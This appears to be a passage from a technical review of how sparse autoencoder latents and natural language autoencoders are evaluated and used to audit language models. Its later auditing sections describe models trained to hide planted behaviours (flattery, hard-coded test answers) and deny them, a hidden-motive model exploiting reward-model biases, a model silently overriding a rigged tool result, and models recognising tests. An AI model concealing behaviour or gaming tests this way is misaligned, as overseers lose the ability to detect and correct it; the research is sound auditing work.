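A latent can score low because it is noisy or because its description is poor. To find out which, Kim and colleagues collect descriptions from three explainers and have a person compare them with the passages that activate the latent. If the passages share a pattern that the explainers missed, the descriptions are poor, and if they share no pattern, the latent is noisy. Agreement among explainers is useful evidence, but they may agree because language models can share the same biases.

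Scoring latents one at a time misses some faults. For example, two latents might each respond to an arbitrary subset of mathematical vocabulary. Each would seem to represent mathematics when examined alone, and only comparing them would show that no meaningful boundary separates them.

### What a high score can miss

If the explainer reads only the strongest examples, its description may not fit the weaker ones. Kim and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing a latent's activations into four levels of strength and sampling five passages from each.

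Even with better examples, a yes-or-no prediction ignores how active the latent is. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, propose a test called DAME, in which the judge uses only the description to rank three passages with low, medium and high activation. A random ranking would be right one time in six. On 80 artificial features, they compared a correct description with one that swapped the high and medium cases but was still right about when the feature was active. The correct description scored higher on DAME for all 80 features, but on yes-or-no tests it did so for at most 22.

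A latent can also miss most instances of a concept while its description scores almost perfectly. For example, an explainer that looked at the activating patches of a joint latent for "dog in row 3" could easily describe the latent as "dog". If 1% of patches show a dog, spread evenly over 14 rows, the latent is inactive on 13 of every 14 dog patches. A perfect judge using the description would still be right about all 50 activating patches. Among 50 random patches that don't activate the latent, it would be wrong only about those that show a dog in another row, an average of 0.46 patches. The description would therefore score about 99.5%.

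A latent's sensitivity is the share of a concept's instances that activate it, which is about 7% in this example. To estimate sensitivity for text, researchers can ask a language model to write new passages that resemble the activating ones and count how many activate the latent. Shafran and colleagues used a related test for neuron groups, with sentences written to fit each group's description. To separate content from location, the new examples have to show dogs in different positions. If they all showed dogs in row 3, the test would not reveal the cases the latent misses.

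Automated interpretability also doesn't measure what a latent does to the network. Chanin showed this by shuffling the atoms of a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so that each latent was active on the same text as before but added another latent's atom to the reconstruction. Chanin also tested an SAE with random weights, adjusted to have about as many active latents as the public SAE. Sparse probing, in the table below, measures how well a simple classifier detects a labelled concept from a few latents, here five. RAVEL tests whether swapping latents changes one attribute of an entity without changing the others.

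| SAE | Automated interpretability | Sparse probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.697 |
| Atoms shuffled | 0.790 | 0.857 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.694 | 0.744 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the atoms destroyed the SAE's ability to edit the model but had no measurable effect on the other two scores, because neither uses the atoms. The RAVEL scores fell well below 0.5, the score for an edit with no effect, presumably because the bad reconstructions spoiled all of the model's answers. In the table, random weights scored about 0.7 on both of the first two tests, so 0.5 is too low a baseline for them.

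An intruder test scores a latent without describing it. A judge receives several passages that activate the latent and one that does not, and has to pick the odd one out. With four activating passages and one intruder, guessing succeeds 20% of the time. Because a bad description cannot lower the score, a failure is better evidence about the latent itself. But the test still starts from activating examples, so the latent for dogs in row 3 would pass easily, and shuffling an SAE's atoms would not change the result.

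### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench combines automated interpretability with seven other metrics. Karvonen and colleagues chose them because most research on SAEs had focused on reconstruction at a given level of sparsity, which can improve without making the latents more useful. They point out that an SAE of unlimited width could reconstruct every activation with a single active latent and still reveal nothing about the network. The metrics fall into four families:

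- Reconstruction metrics test how well the network works when the SAE's output replaces the original activation.
- The interpretability metric is the average automated interpretability score.
- Concept detection covers sparse probing and feature absorption.
- Disentanglement covers RAVEL, unlearning, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP).

The main reconstruction metric is the loss recovered:

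$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the language model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is its loss when the activation is set to zero. If these are 2, 2.2 and 12, the SAE recovers 98% of the loss.

To test unlearning, researchers find latents that are active more often on biology texts than on general ones, and set those latents to negative values whenever they activate. With a good SAE, this makes the model worse at questions about hazardous biology but leaves its other knowledge intact.

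SCR starts with a deliberately biased probe. For example, a probe trained to recognise professions from data in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women may rely on gender instead. Researchers then remove the latents most associated with gender and measure what fraction of the accuracy gap between this probe and an unbiased one this closes.

TPP trains a probe for each of several related classes, such as four professions. It then removes the latents that matter most to one probe and measures how much further that probe's accuracy falls than the average for the others. If the target probe loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 5 on average, the score is 0.15.

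In tests of more than 200 SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP.

### Chanin's audit of the benchmark

In May 2026, Chanin, who helped create SAEBench, published an audit of the metrics meant to measure overall quality. It covers automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and two versions of sparse probing. The original uses five datasets, and the later one, sae-probes, uses 113, with more carefully chosen probe settings.

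The first check, already described for RAVEL, was whether a metric gives the same SAE the same score on repeated runs. Chanin used five runs of each test to calculate the smallest score difference between two SAEs, each tested once, that is reliable at the 95% level.

| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
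| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

TPP is so noisy that one SAE would need almost twice the average score of another to be reliably better.

The second check followed SAEs during training. A sensible metric should improve as an SAE learns, or at least not get steadily worse. When 500 latents were removed, both SCR and TPP declined with training. At its standard setting of 10 latents, SCR also declined for two of the four SAEs in one comparison.

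Chanin also trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, three times each, to see whether the metrics could distinguish similar designs. Only seven of 34 measurements clearly could. Four of these were reconstruction metrics, two were versions of sae-probes, and one was RAVEL's overall score. On several of the others, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. The informative metrics agreed moderately on how to rank SAEs that differed greatly, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but the correlation was only 0.08 for similar SAEs.

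For the third check, Chanin used artificial activations with 16,384 known features. The 35 trained SAEs had only 4,096 latents each, so Chanin assumed each would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. The table shows the rank correlation between each metric and the average similarity of an SAE's atoms to the true features.

| Metric | 10 latents removed | 100 removed | 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
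| TPP, common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rare features | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

At the standard setting, targeted probe perturbation (TPP) was unrelated to the quality of the atoms. It was more closely related to quality when the test used rare features that the SAEs weren't expected to have learned, so it seems to measure something other than atom quality. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) looks reasonable with 10 latents removed, but it gave a perfect SAE, built from the true features, a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents removed, better SAEs tended to score worse. Chanin recommends abandoning both metrics.

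Sparse probing did better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks that involved common features. But its scores can saturate early. In the simplest task, with 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 99%, although the average similarity of their atoms to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin considers sae-probes the most reliable of the metrics tested, but warns that it distinguishes poorly between variants of one design.

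The third check could not include automated interpretability or RAVEL, because artificial features have no meaning that words can describe. Their scores are repeatable, but the audit can't show that they track the true features. The audit also weakens the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs, which did best on five metrics, including both metrics that Chanin rejects.

### Comparing trained SAEs with partly random ones

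If a high score means that an SAE has discovered the network's features, an SAE that is prevented from discovering them should score much lower. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, published in February 2026, tested this with three baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random atoms that never change. Only the encoder and biases can learn.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random atoms. They can move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
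- The frozen encoder has random encoder directions, so training can adjust only the atoms and the thresholds at which latents become active.

The researchers trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on the same 500 million tokens. In the main experiments, each had 73,728 latents and used activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B. In the headline results, the baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability (against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs), 0.69 on sparse probing (against 0.72), and 0.73 on causal editing with RAVEL (against 0.72).

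Each headline figure comes from the best baseline for that metric, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. These are the averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
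| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE on editing but not on probing. The frozen decoder comes close to the trained SAE on probing but not on editing. Across several designs, layers and models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each SAE had only three seeds, so the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons doesn't show that the scores are equal.

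The baselines are also only partly random. Chanin's shuffling experiment showed that automated interpretability and sparse probing depend on when latents are active, not on their atoms. The frozen decoder baseline has a fully trained encoder, so its good probing score doesn't come from random latents. The frozen encoder is the fairer baseline for these two metrics, and it does worse. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7.

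The soft-frozen atoms can learn a good deal too. An atom with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction $d_0$ can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $d_0$. If a true feature points along $u$, the atom can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. The researchers calculate that a random atom has almost no chance of being able to come within 0.8 of a given feature, which is correct. But a similarity of 0.6 is far from random in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where unrelated directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

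A stricter limit is therefore more informative. Requiring a similarity of 0.95, which reduces the possible overlap with a perpendicular feature to about 0.31, lowered the editing score only to 0.681. Freezing the atoms completely lowered it to about 0.55, not much above the 0.5 scored by an edit that does nothing. A small learned component seems to be enough to achieve most of the editing score, but editing with purely random atoms works poorly.

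In the other two settings, a later layer of Gemma and a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 at editing, barely better than an edit with no effect. The baselines scored close to that, but when trained SAEs do this poorly, the test can't be used to distinguish good SAEs from bad ones.

The study also includes an artificial experiment with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When the features varied in frequency, as they probably do in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, mainly the most frequent ones, while TopK recovered 43%. The task may be harder than in a real model because so many features in so few dimensions interfere strongly, but the features were also independent, which should make it easier.

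The experiments show that good reconstruction, easily described latents and success on the usual tests do not prove that an SAE has found the network's features. They don't show that trained SAEs have learned nothing, and the researchers present the work as a criticism of the metrics rather than a verdict on SAEs. They recommend training the same three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each metric. An interpretability score of 0.90 means much more if the best baseline scores 0.70 than if it scores 0.87.

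### Controlling for chance matches

Testing many latents in a large dictionary also produces false matches. If a researcher tests 73,728 latents for an association with sentiment and accepts any result that would occur by chance 1% of the time, about 737 irrelevant latents will pass. Choosing the best latent for each concept, as sparse probing does, favours chance matches for the same reason.

Knockoffs, a technique from statistics, can limit the share of false discoveries. For each latent, the researcher generates an artificial copy that has the same distribution and the same correlations with the other latents, but was made without looking at the sentiment labels. A model then predicts sentiment from the latents and their copies together. Let $W_j$ be the importance of latent $j$ minus the importance of its copy. For an irrelevant latent, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive, so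 the number of large negative values estimates how many of the large positive values are due to chance. The researcher chooses the smallest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j: W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

and keeps the latents with $W_j \ge t$. If 40 latents lie above the threshold and three lie below its negative, the ratio is $4/40$. The selection then meets a limit of $q = 0.1$, which means that on average at most 10% of the selected latents should be false discoveries.

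The guarantee depends on good copies, which are hard to make for latents that are usually zero and often active together. The method also tests whether a latent adds information that the others don't provide. If an SAE has two nearly identical sentiment latents, neither adds much to the other, and the method may miss both.

Knockoffs wouldn't solve the problem that the random baselines reveal. A random direction in a large dictionary can correlate with sentiment in a way that holds up on new text. The method would correctly count that direction as a discovery, even if the network never uses it.

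### Whether interpretable latents steer better

One reason to want interpretable latents is to control a model with them. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether more interpretable SAEs are also better for steering. The researchers trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, and measured interpretability with SAEBench's automated score. To steer a model, they added a multiple of a latent's atom to the activation while the model followed an instruction. A language model then rated the output from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, adherence to the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

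Across all 90 SAEs, the rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between interpretability and steering was 0.298. This means that in a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one is also better at steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, in the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active latents. With 520 or more active latents, it was slightly negative, though not reliably different from zero.

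Many latents have little effect on a model's output, so Wang and colleagues looked for those with a larger effect. They amplified each latent and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed. Steering with the latents that caused the largest changes scored 52.5% higher on average than steering with latents chosen by an earlier method. After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering performance was about zero.

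That second result is limited because, according to the paper's outline of the method, it compares interpretability with each SAE's gain from selection. This gain can be unrelated to interpretability even if the final score is related to it. Both analyses also compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the latents that are easiest to describe within one SAE are better or worse for steering. Still, a correlation of 0.298 is too weak to justify choosing an SAE for steering by its interpretability score.

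### Scoring a dictionary as a whole

Most of these metrics score latents one at a time or average over a sample. In October 2026, Zhang and Wang proposed judging the latents together, by whether they form a good set of units for explaining the network, which they call an atomic interpretable unit basis. Ideally, latents and concepts would match one to one. From this they derive four requirements: the latents should not duplicate each other, they should cover all the concepts, none should mix concepts, and each should be active on some inputs. A fifth requirement, that only a few latents are active on each input, reflects the limit on how much a person can take in.

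Joint scoring would change how much each latent counts. Zhang and Wang define a latent's dominance as its average share of the total activation:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|z_i(x)|}{\sum_j |z_j(x)|}$$

If three latents are active on an input with values of 6, 3 and 1, their shares of the total activation are 60%, 30% and 10%. In one study of SAEs, the ten most frequently active latents typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation. If those ten were the only unclear latents in a dictionary of 10,000, 99.9% of the latents would be clear, but they would account for only 92.2% of the activation.

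Zhang and Wang applied DAME to more than 28,000 latents from over 600 SAEs. For the most dominant quarter of latents, the judge ranked the passages correctly 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small and did not appear in two of the seven designs, but it persisted when they compared latents that were active equally often.

Some dominant latents may represent a single property that is hard to describe. For example, an explainer might not guess from a list of passages that a latent tracks the distance from the last full stop. A separate test on artificial data avoids this objection because it uses known concepts and no judge. In that test, too, the activity of dominant latents was less often confined to one concept. However, Zhang and Wang overstate the role of dominant latents when they describe them as those that contribute most to the model's computation,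 because a latent with a large share of the activation may not have a large effect on the output.

Dominant latents were also more likely to have near-duplicates, which Zhang and Wang define as latents whose atoms have a cosine similarity above 0.7. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They were rarely active together, but their atoms had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either atom to the model's activations made the same next word more likely. Each latent would look interpretable on its own. Zhang and Wang call this pattern feature sharding, and warn that an explanation based on such latents would confuse what the latents contribute with the contexts that activate them.

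A dictionary that splits "dog" by row might show the same pattern. The duplicate test would miss joint atoms like those in the earlier illustration because their similarity is only 0.5. If the position part of each atom were half as long as the content part, the similarity would be 0.8 and the test would flag them.

Both cases would violate the requirement not to mix concepts, but only if the examiner has listed "dog" and "row 3" as separate concepts. If the list contains "dog in row 3", the joint latent matches that concept perfectly. Zhang and Wang accept that the requirement applies only to a fixed set of concepts at a stated level of detail, and nobody has a complete list for a real language model.

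## Whether the features can support an audit

An audit of an AI model checks whether the model has properties that its users or the public should know about, ideally in a way that outsiders can verify. An auditor might use features to find a hidden problem or to certify that there is none. Certifying is much harder because the auditor has to know what the features leave out.

### What an examiner needs

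Suppose a hospital is considering a network that diagnoses disease from X-rays. The developer admits that the network used to rely on a marker that one clinic puts in the upper left corner of its scans, but says that an SAE had a latent for "marker in the upper left" and that removing it solved the problem. Before accepting this, an examiner would need four things:

- The description has to hold on new scans. The latent should be active whenever there is a marker in the upper left and inactive otherwise, not only on the scans that the developer used to name it.
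- Other people have to be able to repeat the result. Many latents have no counterpart when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random seed, so the examiner would want to find the marker latent in a second SAE.
- The examiner has to know the latent's causal effect. Removing it should stop the marker from affecting the diagnosis without changing how the network uses other evidence.
- There has to be a bound on what the latent leaves out. The network may also store the marker in other latents or in the reconstruction error, as image transformers do with a patch's position.

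Good benchmark scores can't replace these checks, because several of the usual metrics are unreliable. Small, deliberate changes to an input can also change which latents are active, so a latent's description that holds on ordinary inputs may fail on altered ones.

The bound is the hardest requirement to meet. If an SAE explains 85% of the variance and the marker accounts for 1%, the marker could lie entirely in the 15% that the SAE misses. The examiner could instead test the edited network directly, by adding the marker to scans that lack it. As a rule of thumb, if something never happens in $n$ random trials, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about $3/n$. If the marker changes none of 3,000 diagnoses, it probably affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 scans of that kind. The SAE would help the examiner decide to test for a marker, but it isn't used in the test itself.

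Finding a problem is less demanding than certifying that a network has no hidden ones. A latent with an inaccurate description can still lead the examiner to the marker, and a test of the network's behaviour can then confirm the problem. To certify the network, the examiner would also need to know how often the search misses problems.

### Known and unknown concepts

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that classifiers built on SAE latents were worse than linear probes on the original activations at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The gap was wider for kinds of request that were absent from the training data. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, other practical uses of SAEs, such as lie detection, have also generally failed to beat simpler methods.

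Peng and colleagues (2025) replied that such tests use SAEs for the wrong job, because harmful intent is a known concept and SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown ones. The two positions are compatible. Discovering unknown concepts is well suited to an audit, because an examiner often doesn't know what is wrong with a model.

Even if the dictionary contains the right latent, the examiner still has to notice it among tens of thousands of others and work out what it implies about the model's behaviour.

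### Searching for planted behaviours

The benchmark *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) tests whether auditors can do this. It uses 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B that were trained to have hidden behaviours. The 14 behaviours include flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and passing off code with hard-coded test answers as a complete solution.

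Each behaviour comes in four versions. The researchers instilled it using either example conversations or invented documents that describe the model as behaving that way. They then trained the model not to admit to the behaviour, using either supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates replies that reveal nothing, or a method called KTO, which also penalises replies that reveal the behaviour.

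The auditor is another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target, and in most settings it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if a language model judges that at least one guess is right. The auditor ran 16 times on each target in each tool setting, for a total of 896 runs per setting.

The SAE tool used a public SAE made for the original Llama model. The researchers ran each target on 50 general prompts and collected the 50 most active latents at every token in one layer. A language model then discarded the tokens whose latents had no common theme, because the unfiltered output was too long and noisy for the agent.

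Three of the other tools change how the target produces text. Text completion has it continue plain text with no chat format, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling forces its reply to begin with chosen words. In the "scaffolded" versions, another language model writes many varied prompts for the agent. These are some of the overall success rates:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
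|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Of the tools in the table, only steering needs access to the model's activations. SAEs also need it, but Sheshadri and colleagues report that SAEs provided little benefit on any type of target. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, did better, as did a form of steering that pushes the target towards admitting its behaviour. Each beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

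Whether looking inside the target helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target. The five tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on targets trained on documents and then fine-tuned not to admit their behaviour. The tools made almost no difference on the corresponding targets trained on conversations, and they lowered the success rate by more than three percentage points on targets trained with KTO.

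SAEs did help with one target, which criticised proposals to regulate AI only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE, whose latents for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. Sheshadri and colleagues chose this example because the tool made a difference, so it isn't typical. On the same target, the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, 15 with scaffolded prefilling and 15 with text completion.

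Another target model hard-coded answers to programming tests, and the SAE revealed a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Even with this relevant latent, the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for hard-coded answers. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a gap between tools and agents. A more capable agent might make better use of the same latents, so the result partly reflects the agent's ability.

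The targets may also be unrepresentative. Fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour can leave unusually clear traces, which would make these models easier to audit than models whose problems developed gradually. On the other hand, an SAE made for the original Llama may have no latent for something that fine-tuning introduced.

AuditBench measures how well an auditor finds problems, but not whether it can recognise a model without any. Every target has a planted behaviour, and the agent may submit nine wrong guesses along with the right one. At these success rates, a clean result would provide limited reassurance even if the auditor never raised a false alarm. If one model in ten has a hidden behaviour and the auditor finds 58% of them, a clean result lowers the chance of a hidden behaviour from 10% to about 4.5%. On conversation-trained targets with KTO, the hardest type, the average success rate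 across tools was 22.2%, so a clean result would lower the chance only to about 8%.

### Features in a developer's own audit

Anthropic used SAE features when it examined its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

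The researchers used an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly each feature contributes to a particular output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem, and they contributed more to the output than a feature for "ends in 92" that was active on the tool's result. This suggests that the model had already worked out an answer and relied on it instead of the tool's.

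The SAE features helped explain a behaviour that automated testing had already found, but they can't show how often the model ignores its tools in other situations. Anthropic has also used simpler methods for concepts that researchers can name in advance. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic's audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, used a linear probe to estimate that the model recognised it was in a test 8 to 17% of the time.

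### Latents close to the cutoff

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about cause and effect until someone tests it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a well-known test on Claude Haiku 3.5. When the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, a graph shows a Texas feature contributing to the answer "Austin". Researchers suppressed that feature and activated one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The original model produced this second answer, so the test doesn't depend entirely on the graph being right.

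Without such a test, a graph can be badly wrong about how one latent affects the next layer's latents. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, November 2026) traced one source of error to the TopK rule, which keeps only the $k$ highest-scoring latents. The standard graph predicts how an intervention changes the scores, but it does not account for changes in which latents are active.

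Suppose that three latents in the next layer have scores of 5, 3 and 2.9, and that $k$ is 2. Removing a latent in the earlier layer lowers the second score by 0.2:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values before the intervention | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Standard graph's prediction | 5 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Actual values afterwards | 5 | 0 | 2.9 |

The small change in score moves the second latent below the third, so the second switches off and the third switches on. The graph predicts only a slight weakening of the second latent and misses nearly all of the change.

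Such switches are common. In five pairs of public TopK SAEs on small Pythia models, removing one latent changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. In those cases, the latents that switched on or off accounted for an average of 73 to 84% of the squared change in the code. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, where a latent's value rises gradually from zero instead of jumping, the latents that switched accounted for only 5%.

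Li proposes a "margin graph", which applies the TopK rule again after predicting the new scores. In the main pair of SAEs, this reduced the median relative error from 0.739 to 0.121, where predicting no change would score 1. In a test of subject-verb agreement, however, the margin graph predicted the model's output less accurately than the standard graph did. The latents that switched on or off implied a larger change than actually occurred in the model's activations. A graph can therefore predict the SAE's code accurately and still overstate the change in the network.

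These results come from small models and one task, and the graph for Opus 4.6 may not have the same fault. Still, an examiner should make the change and run the model again before relying on a particular link in a graph. Rerunning it gives the exact effect, and in Li's timings it was also faster than calculating a margin graph.

### Explanations in plain English

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the dictionary with text. Anthropic introduced its version in May 2026. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser $V$, receives an activation $h$ and writes a short description of it. A second copy, the reconstructor $R$, reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average of

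$$\|h - R(V(h))\|^2$$

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense when it receives an activation, so the researchers first train both copies on Claude's summaries of the text that produced each activation. The reconstructor then continues to learn by regression, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning and earns a higher reward when its descriptions lead to a better reconstruction. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to its initial style.

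The NLA's output is in words, so an auditor doesn't have to guess what a latent means from its strongest examples. This helped in the audit of Opus 4.6, early versions of which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They found translated prompts paired with untranslated answers in that data.

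Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs in an auditing game. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training data included documents about a fictional study, which claimed that the reward models used to train AI systems share 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal this. To win, an auditing agent had to discover that the target knew its odd behaviours exploited these biases.

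Anthropic's announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA won 12 to 15% of the time without access to the target's training data. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs didn't reliably help in any setting. They revealed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them.

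The NLA had one advantage in this comparison because it began as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained knowledge of the fictional study. Both methods trained on general data that didn't mention the study. The NLA's descriptions sometimes named the study even when the prompt was unrelated. This is still useful to an examiner, because the target has the same knowledge, but it doesn't prove that the particular activation contained what the NLA described. In earlier experiments with the same target, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the target's own data and failed with one trained on data without the fictional study.

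The result also depended on the NLA's layer and the data the agents could search. An NLA trained just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, but one trained two thirds of the way through did not. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the documents about the study, searching worked well and adding the NLA did not improve the results.

### When a description identifies an activation but is wrong

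Šekrst and Geld argue that successful reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true. Suppose a verbaliser always writes "cat" for a dog on the left and "boat" for a dog on the right. A reconstructor trained alongside it could learn this code and recover both activations perfectly, even though both descriptions are false.

The researchers looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the NLA doesn't seem to depend on exact wording. But this test would miss a word that is consistently wrong. If the NLA uses "cat" to stand for a dog on the left, the French word for "cat" can still stand for the same thing.

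NLAs sometimes make false claims, such as inventing quotations or naming people who aren't in the text, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Claims about general themes were more accurate than specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy for checking individual claims. These checks cover only claims about the input text, and claims about what the model is planning or assuming are much harder to verify.

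According to Anthropic, the NLA found signs that the model recognised a test on 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. The measure rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from recognising tests, and it tended to fall when they made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a representation of "this prompt looks artificial" would probably respond in the same way. The experiments show that the NLA detects something related to testing, but they don't settle what the model represents.

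Other results are mixed. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an independently developed method whose descriptions could be used to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the retrained model and had an NLA describe the difference. The description revealed the word for most of the models. An examiner would need access to both versions to use this approach.

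Causal tests give NLAs some support. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the NLA's description at the end of the first line suggested the model planned to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activation. This produced the intended rhyme about half the time. In another test, the descriptions said the model would be rewarded for even numbers, and the researchers edited them to say it would be penalized. The model then gave more odd numbers, although the edit didn't mention them.

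An NLA gives no bound on what it misses. Anthropic's NLAs explain 60 to 80% of the variance in one layer, and that figure doesn't cover other layers. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so examining every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. In one experiment, the descriptions of 50 tokens sampled from each long response showed fewer signs that the model recognised it was being tested than the model had stated openly in its answers. A lack of warning signs in a sample is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

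### Are single neurons already readable?

An examiner may not need a dictionary or a verbaliser. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026 by Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire, argues that most neurons in large language models have one main meaning. His preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, are that about 90% of "neuron poles" (apparently the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

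Cammarata proposes that neurons acquire related meanings as they generalise. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". A neuron in an older image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and was a standard example of unrelated concepts sharing a unit. He now describes it as a detector of pointed, V-like shapes. If he is right, researchers attributed some neurons' responses to superposition because they had failed to find the common theme.

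Neurons would have two practical advantages over SAE latents in an audit. Two examiners with the same model would study the same neurons, but they could find different latents if they used different SAEs. A neuron's value is also part of the network's own computation, so there is no reconstruction error to account for. However, a list of neurons would leave out what the attention layers do.

The claimed progress is hard to measure because the 2023 and current figures use different standards. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. He now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The earlier study, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes it, found 5,203 neurons for which a short explanation written by GPT-4 captured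 more than half of the variance in activity. A neuron with one main meaning can fail that test if many of its weaker activations have other causes.

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers Cammarata's definition of a single meaning too loose. "V-like shape" may be a real concept or a label broad enough to cover a mixed set of examples. Testing the description on new pictures, including some that activate the neuron only weakly, would help show which it is.

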